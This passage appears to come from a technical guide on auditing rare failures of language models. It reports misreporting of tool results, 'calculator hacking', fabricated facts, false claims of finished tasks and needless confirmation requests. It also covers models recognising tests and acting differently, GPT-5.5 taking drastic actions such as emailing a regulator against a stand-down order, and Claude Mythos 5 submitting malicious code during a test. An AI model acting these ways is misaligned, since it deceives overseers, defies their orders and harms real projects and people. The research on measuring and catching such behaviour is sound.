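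Yang and colleagues change the model's weights by training a copy to produce the rare event more often, rather than by adding random noise as sandbagging tests do. The training also penalizes differences from the original model's token probabilities. The researchers then sample replies from the copy and reweight them to estimate how often the original model would produce the event.

This method can start without examples of the failure, but it needs a *surrogate*, a measurable quantity that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely. For a destructive command that requires special permissions, the surrogate might be the probability that the policy issues the command, regardless of permissions. This would also favor harmless attempts without permission, but the auditor can discard those. A surrogate that overlooks some failures is worse because the copy may almost never produce them.

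Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events. They mostly chose the appearance of a particular token in a short output, because they could calculate its true probability precisely. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value, which is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. But the models had at most about 2.6 billion parameters and the outputs at most 50 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about long agent tasks.

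### Copying promising rollouts

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid altering the policy. Their method has four steps:

1. Start many replies to the same prompt and give each an equal share of the total weight.
2. Pause after some tokens and group the partial replies by a signal of how likely they are to end in failure, such as the model's activations.
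3. Copy replies in small groups and drop some from large ones, keeping each group's total weight the same.
4. Continue, repeat the grouping at later pauses, and add up the final weights of the replies that fail.

Suppose an auditor starts 100 replies, each with a weight of 1%, and two of them look risky at the first pause. The auditor replaces those two with 50 copies and keeps 50 of the other 98. Each risky copy has a weight of 2%/50 = 0.04%. If five of the risky copies and none of the other replies end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.04% = 0.2%.

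The unaltered model writes every token, and Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the auditor groups the replies. Good groups make it more precise. If the definition of failure changes, the auditor can reuse the same replies, whereas an altered model may have concentrated on the wrong kind of failure. But the 50 copies come from only two beginnings, so they are not independent, and the estimate could be far off if those two are unusual.

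Copying does not help with a greedy chatbot, because every copy would continue the same way. It could work for a greedy game agent if the game has random events, since copies of a saved position would then develop differently.

All these methods give an estimate for one prompt, which may not hold if the wording changes even slightly. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama 3.1 8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewording. Plain sampling of 10,000 replies could easily check the higher figure but can't confirm the lower one. An auditor also needs to know how risk varies across the prompts that users send.

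### Forecasting the riskiest query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the risk from a large number of queries using a much smaller test. They started from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behavior. This probability is informative even when no test reply shows the behavior. For example, a query with an elicitation probability of 1% suggests that another with a probability of 50% may exist.

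They forecast three quantities for a deployment with n queries:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- *Behavior frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one of the n queries produces the behavior when the model answers each once. It equals 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i.

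Aggregate risk can be high even if every query is nearly safe. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1-in-100,000 chance, it is 63%.

The forecast converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For many distributions, extreme value theory predicts that the logarithm of this share falls along a nearly straight line among the highest scores:

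log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a below zero.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of n queries, they look for the score Q that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S(Q) = 1/n gives

−log n = aQ + b,

and therefore

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The forecast probability is exp(−exp(−Q)). Jones and colleagues write log n − b instead of log n + b, which appears to be a sign error. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) write the formula with the plus sign in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

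Suppose an auditor tests 900 queries and the fitted line has a = −2 and b = −10. The forecasts are then as follows.

| Number of queries | Score Q | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | −1.60 | 0.7% |
| 9,000 | −0.45 | 21% |
| 90,000 | 0.70 | 61% |
| 900,000 | 1.86 | 86% |

With the wrong sign, the forecast for 900 queries would be above 99.9%, which would contradict the test results used to fit the line. The auditor can also start from a score and use the line to estimate what fraction of queries exceed it. An elicitation probability of 50% has a score of 0.37, and the line predicts that about one query in 46,000 exceeds that score.

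### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, all seeking hazardous scientific information. Jones and colleagues divided these into small test sets and larger simulated deployments. They studied two Claude models and the corresponding base models. For most tests, they calculated the probability of one fixed harmful reply to each query. This calculation takes a single pass through the network, but excludes all other replies that give the same information.

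Forecasts of the worst-query risk among 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average, so a factor of ten is not a safe margin for an auditor.

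The method underestimated the risk in 34% of the misuse forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 100,000 different system prompts and answered multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power or resisting a shutdown. On individual questions, the forecasts were too low about 24% of the time.

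In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues also sampled replies to 10,000 queries, usually 100 per query, and searched them for a key piece of harmful information. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in the deployment, the forecast predicted the change 75% of the time. This is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but the extrapolation was shorter. None of the experiments came close to the billions of queries that a popular chatbot receives.

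### When the test set lacks a kind of query

The forecasts assume that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often resemble future ones, but note that attackers may change their queries in response to the model and that users may find new applications for it. A forecast extrapolated from ordinary past queries would not account for attacks invented later.

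Even when test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, the test set can miss rare prompts that appear in deployment. In one experiment by Schwarzer and Niekum, 0.32% of the prompts were unusually effective attempts to make a model reveal a password. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. So the ten highest test scores usually come only from the weaker prompts, and the line fitted to them can be far too low.

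Schwarzer and Niekum found similar errors with real user prompts that a dataset labeled toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested (270 million to 32 billion parameters). In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast for 2,050 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60.

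They also found that random variation in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk in fewer than half of their tests. This upward bias is not a dependable safety margin, because the error from a missing kind of query can easily outweigh it.

They propose training the model so that its highest risks follow the line more closely. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords. But training creates a new policy, so the auditor would have to repeat any earlier tests. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model may learn to lower the measured risk without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply.

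An auditor who can't retrain the model can sort the test queries by type, check whether one type dominates the highest scores, and collect more queries of any type that seems underrepresented. To forecast risk for the original mix of query types, the auditor needs to weight the added queries.

### Forecasts for greedy models

Greedy decoding gives this method almost no usable data. Apart from rounding errors, a greedy model gives the same reply to a query every time, so each elicitation probability is either 0 or 1, and the corresponding score is minus or plus infinity. If no test query produces the behavior, every score is minus infinity and the auditor cannot fit a line.

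An auditor can get around this for a single choice between two answers. The greedy model picks an answer exactly when that answer's probability at T = 1 is above 50%, so the auditor can fit the line to those probabilities and forecast how many queries will exceed 50%. Jones and colleagues did this for the misaligned actions, using test sets in which no probability exceeded 50%. Their forecasts of how often the model would choose the misaligned answer were off by a factor of about 11 on average.

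This does not extend to long replies. When a model samples, it may have a 60% chance of showing some behavior, spread over thousands of different replies, while its greedy reply does not show the behavior. For a greedy chatbot, the auditor has to run the greedy model on many prompts or reweight a set of riskier ones. The auditor can use elicitation probabilities measured at T = 1 to choose which prompts to try, but not as the greedy model's failure rate.

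## Checking audit results against deployment

The surest way to learn whether an audit's findings hold in deployment is to measure the same behavior in deployed rollouts. If the rates differ, the auditor also needs to know why. That takes three sets of rollouts:

- *Deployed rollouts*: the deployed policy runs without interference.
- *Noisy rollouts*: a perturbation continues from start to finish.
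- *Handover rollouts*: the same perturbation affects only the opening, and the deployed policy takes over at a fixed step.

In every set of rollouts, the auditor counts the behavior over the same steps, all after the handover step. The deployed policy makes all the counted choices in both the deployed and the handover rollouts, so apart from chance, a difference between these two sets must come from the states that the perturbed openings led to. The noisy and handover rollouts have the same kind of opening, so a difference between them must come from the noise that continues after the opening.

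### One behavior, three rates

Suppose a booking agent sometimes charges a customer's card before the customer confirms. The agent runs at T = 1 in deployment. An auditor tests it at T = 1.5, with a handover after the fourth reply, and collects 2,000 conversations for each set.

| Rollouts | First four replies | Later replies | Conversations with an unconfirmed charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | T = 1 | T = 1 | 20 (1.0%) |
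| Handover | T = 1.5 | T = 1 | 36 (1.8%) |
| Noisy | T = 1.5 | T = 1.5 | 120 (6.0%) |

The noisy rate is 6%, compared with a deployed rate of 1%. Of the 5-point increase, 0.8 points come from the unusual openings and 4.2 from the high temperature in later replies. The auditor should report 1% as the deployed rate. The handover result is weak evidence that strange text early in a conversation makes the agent more careless, since the effect of the openings could plausibly be from 0.1 to 1.5 points.

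The 4.2 points still combine two effects. A high temperature can cause an unconfirmed charge directly, or it can produce a confusing sentence in the sixth reply that leads to a charge in the seventh. To separate the two effects, the auditor can take the text that came just before each charge in the noisy rollouts and sample the deployed policy's next reply many times. If the deployed policy seldom charges the card, the temperature probably caused most of the charges directly.

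Without handover rollouts, an auditor can miss opposite effects that cancel out. If strange openings made the agent more cautious and a high temperature made it more careless, the noisy rate might match the deployed rate by coincidence, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the perturbation made no difference.

The same design works for other perturbations. For weight noise, the altered network writes the opening and the original network continues. For game agents, Witty and colleagues ran the handover rollouts with random actions. If some games end during the opening, the auditor should report how many, because the remaining games may be the easier ones.

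No real user has answered a perturbed chatbot's replies, so the auditor has to simulate the users. Chatbots therefore need an extra set of rollouts, in which the deployed policy talks to the simulated users without any perturbation. The auditor should compare the handover rollouts with this set, because any gap between it and real deployment comes from the test environment and not from the perturbation.

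### What to record

For each set of rollouts, an audit report should give the model version, the dates, the system prompt, the tools and all sampling settings. It should also describe how the auditor produced the openings, when the handover took place, and which rollouts the auditor left out.

The report should give counts as well as percentages and specify whether they are per reply or per conversation. If a language model labels the behavior, it needs the same instructions for every set, and the report should give its error rate. In the booking example, wrongly flagging one conversation in 200 could account for half of the deployed rate.

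The auditor should also write down a forecast of the deployed rate before looking at the deployment results. Otherwise, the auditor can easily settle on whichever way of counting makes the audit look most accurate.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer who wants a forecast before release has no deployed rollouts of the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, started from conversations with earlier models instead. Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

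1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior.
4. Have a language model with fixed instructions label each known kind. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that behavior.
5. After release, label real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

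The users' messages are real, and the new model writes only the last reply. The older model wrote the assistant's earlier turns, so those turns are off-policy for the new model.

The OpenAI researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out enterprise accounts, conversations with file attachments, and requests from other companies' software, so the results may not hold for those uses.

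The researchers forecast the rates of 20 behaviors for GPT-5.4. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as misreporting what a tool had returned. The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the methods they were comparing against. Both errors had favored deployment simulation.

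### Forecasts and outcomes

One of those comparison methods uses *challenging prompts*, real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well this method and deployment simulation predicted whether a behavior would become more or less common with a new release. Across three releases, both methods applied in 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), and challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

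Three of the six cases where the challenging prompts failed involved extremist content. No model gave an unsafe reply to those prompts, so they could not predict the direction of change. When smaller changes are included, deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts were right in 16, so the advantage of deployment simulation was mostly in predicting large changes.

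In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts of the rates themselves were off by a median factor of 1.5. A simpler method is to assume that every behavior will stay as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation did not beat this assumption overall. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

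| Behavior | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Previous model's rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The scoring rule partly explains the overall result. If a share q of replies showed a behavior and the forecast was p, the penalty is

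−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)],

and a lower average is better. Common behaviors have far more influence on this score than rare ones. Without fabricated facts, deployment simulation would have come out ahead. Without misreported tool results, it would have been much further behind. The comparison therefore depends heavily on a few behaviors.

Deployment simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. An auditor can't use this to choose a method for each behavior, because nobody knows before release which rates will change.

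### Old openings or a mismatched environment

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently from the old one, or because the test environment differs from the real service. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies to openings from its own deployment. They could then compare three rates:

actual / forecast = (actual / rate on own openings) × (rate on own openings / forecast).

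The ratio of the actual rate to the rate on GPT-5.4's own openings measures the error from the environment, because both rates come from the same model and the same source of openings. The ratio of the rate on GPT-5.4's own openings to the forecast measures the error from using old openings, because both come from the same model and environment.

The environment was the main source of the largest errors. The largest was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21. If the environment had matched the real service perfectly, the old openings would still have caused errors, but only up to a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8.

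Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error arose because they sampled from the model with different software than ChatGPT used, a problem they have since fixed. The two sampling systems may differ in many ways, so this doesn't show that temperature caused the error, although temperature can affect behaviors such as refusal. The error shows that an auditor can get a badly wrong rate even with the right model and realistic conversations.

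Errors from the openings and the environment can also cancel out. If the environment halves a rate and the old openings double it, the forecast will be exactly right, but the same method may fail for the next model.

The deployed rate itself changes over time. For a typical behavior, it varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, and the variation is also a reason to record the dates of every sample.

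### New and rare behaviors

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new form of misalignment the researchers knew of in this traffic. When they later tried their automated search, it found the behavior in simulated conversations, so the search would have revealed the problem before release. For GPT-5.4, the forecast badly underestimated how often the same behavior would occur.

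Finding one fairly common behavior, calculator hacking, is limited evidence that the search would find others. For GPT-5.4, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misalignment. They took this as evidence that none occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, a rate that would produce about 20 cases in the sample on average. The calculation assumes that the search never misses a behavior that appears at least ten times, and a single success can't establish that.

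OpenAI does not expect deployment simulation to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. To study rarer failures, an auditor has to extrapolate from the sample or search for them deliberately.

More data of the same kind will not reveal every failure. If the previous model could not book flights, its users had little reason to ask for bookings, so their conversations are a poor test of how the new model handles such requests. The method also simulates only one reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but the graders labeled behavior only in the final reply. This test could still miss a failure that builds up gradually without any single reply looking wrong.

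### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's work is harder to replay because each step may depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the results of the agent's tool calls. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.4 as the original agent and GPT-5.5 as the new one.

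To produce realistic results, the tool simulator could read the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, and look up past tool results in a database. It could also read data from network services without changing anything.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. The simulated continuation fooled this judge 11.6% of the time without these sources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A better judge might still notice differences, and a difference too small to notice could still affect what the agent does.

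Replaying GPT-5.4's own sessions with GPT-5.4 is a more direct check. The rates of misbehavior in the replays roughly matched the real ones, just about within the margin of error. This is good evidence that replay works for those sessions. But when a new agent takes a different path, the original session is less useful for simulating the tools, so they may be least realistic where the new agent's behavior has changed most.

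### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside auditors rarely have access to a developer's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given behavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

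*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested five models in the same way and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. For six behaviors linked to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviors. WildChat contains little work of this kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as in real use.

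Outside auditors usually can't read a model's full chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for the dishonest and other misaligned behaviors rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for one of them, presenting uncertain information as certain, roughly tripled. WildChat is therefore useful for rough comparisons of how models behave in ordinary conversation, but a poor basis for estimating how often an agent will misbehave.

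### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, can also distort an audit. If the model behaves better in tests than in real use, an auditor will underestimate the risk even if the audit uses all the deployed settings.

Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and judge whether each came from a test. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

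These results show that GPT-5.2 can recognize a test when asked, but not that it was considering the possibility while it worked. Its chain of thought was therefore also searched. In 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, it wrote that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in production. In 62% to 76% of samples, it reasoned about how it was being overseen, compared with 0.12% in production. In simulated deployment, the rates for the detector and both kinds of reasoning were within a factor of 2.6 of their production rates.

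An auditor can run the same detector on deployed, noisy and handover rollouts. If it flags many more handover rollouts than deployed ones, the perturbed openings may be changing the model's behavior by making the conversation look like a test.

A model can also recognize a test without writing anything about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for unstated awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They used natural-language autoencoders to describe in words the model's activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of these descriptions indicated a test.

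By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, it never said it was being tested. The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from the internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they shifted the activations towards evaluation awareness and fell when they shifted them the other way. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged.

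The percentages are useful only for comparing tests or conditions. If the researchers had read 500 tokens per transcript instead of 50, they would probably have flagged more transcripts. In a blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model openly stated. The descriptions also contain many false details, and they don't show whether the awareness changed the model's behavior.

### Making audits more realistic

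Replaying real conversations does little to test dangerous situations that users rarely create, so auditors also need artificial conversations. Many use Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents a scenario, plays the user and makes up tool results for the model under test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents two ways to make such audits more convincing.

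In *critique refinement*, Petri's model drafts several versions of each step. A copy of the tested model criticizes the drafts, and another copy picks the version that looks most like real use. The other technique, *DISH*, runs the tested model inside a real coding agent's software, such as Claude Code, with the agent's usual system prompt and tools.

The researchers then showed the tested model an audit transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. If it could not tell them apart, it would pick the audit about half the time. The table shows how often it picked the audit.

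| Tested model | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even the improved audits were usually easy to recognize. In coding audits, DISH raised the figure from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but to no more than 3% for four other models. Unusual tasks were not the only clue, since neither technique alone reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 even when audits began with the first messages of 50 real coding sessions.

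In one comparison, audits made more realistic by critique refinement scored lower for concerning behavior than the most concerning branch of longer audits that used a similar amount of computing power. The longer audits had up to 235 steps instead of 30, divided among several branches. Selection may explain some of the difference, because the longer audits typically had five to nine branches to choose from and each refined audit had only one. Compared with ordinary 30-step audits, critique refinement raised the scores for concerning behavior in three of the four models and lowered them only in GPT-5.5.

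The type of behavior also changed. In ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's score came from drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator. It took these when it had found evidence of wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and had no human to contact. The refined audits never combined those conditions. Sonnet 4.6 had refused harmful requests when ordinary audits made the harm obvious, but in the refined audits it more often went along with harmful requests that were part of routine work.

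Critique refinement therefore changed both the situations the models faced and how realistic those situations looked, and we can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed. To measure the effect of realism alone, an auditor would have to keep the task and the degree of temptation the same and change only the signs that the situation is a test.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. In simulated replays, the model often attacked even where, when asked directly, it answered that this would harm real people. Its reasoning often gave invalid grounds for treating the targets as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend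 that evaluators treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.
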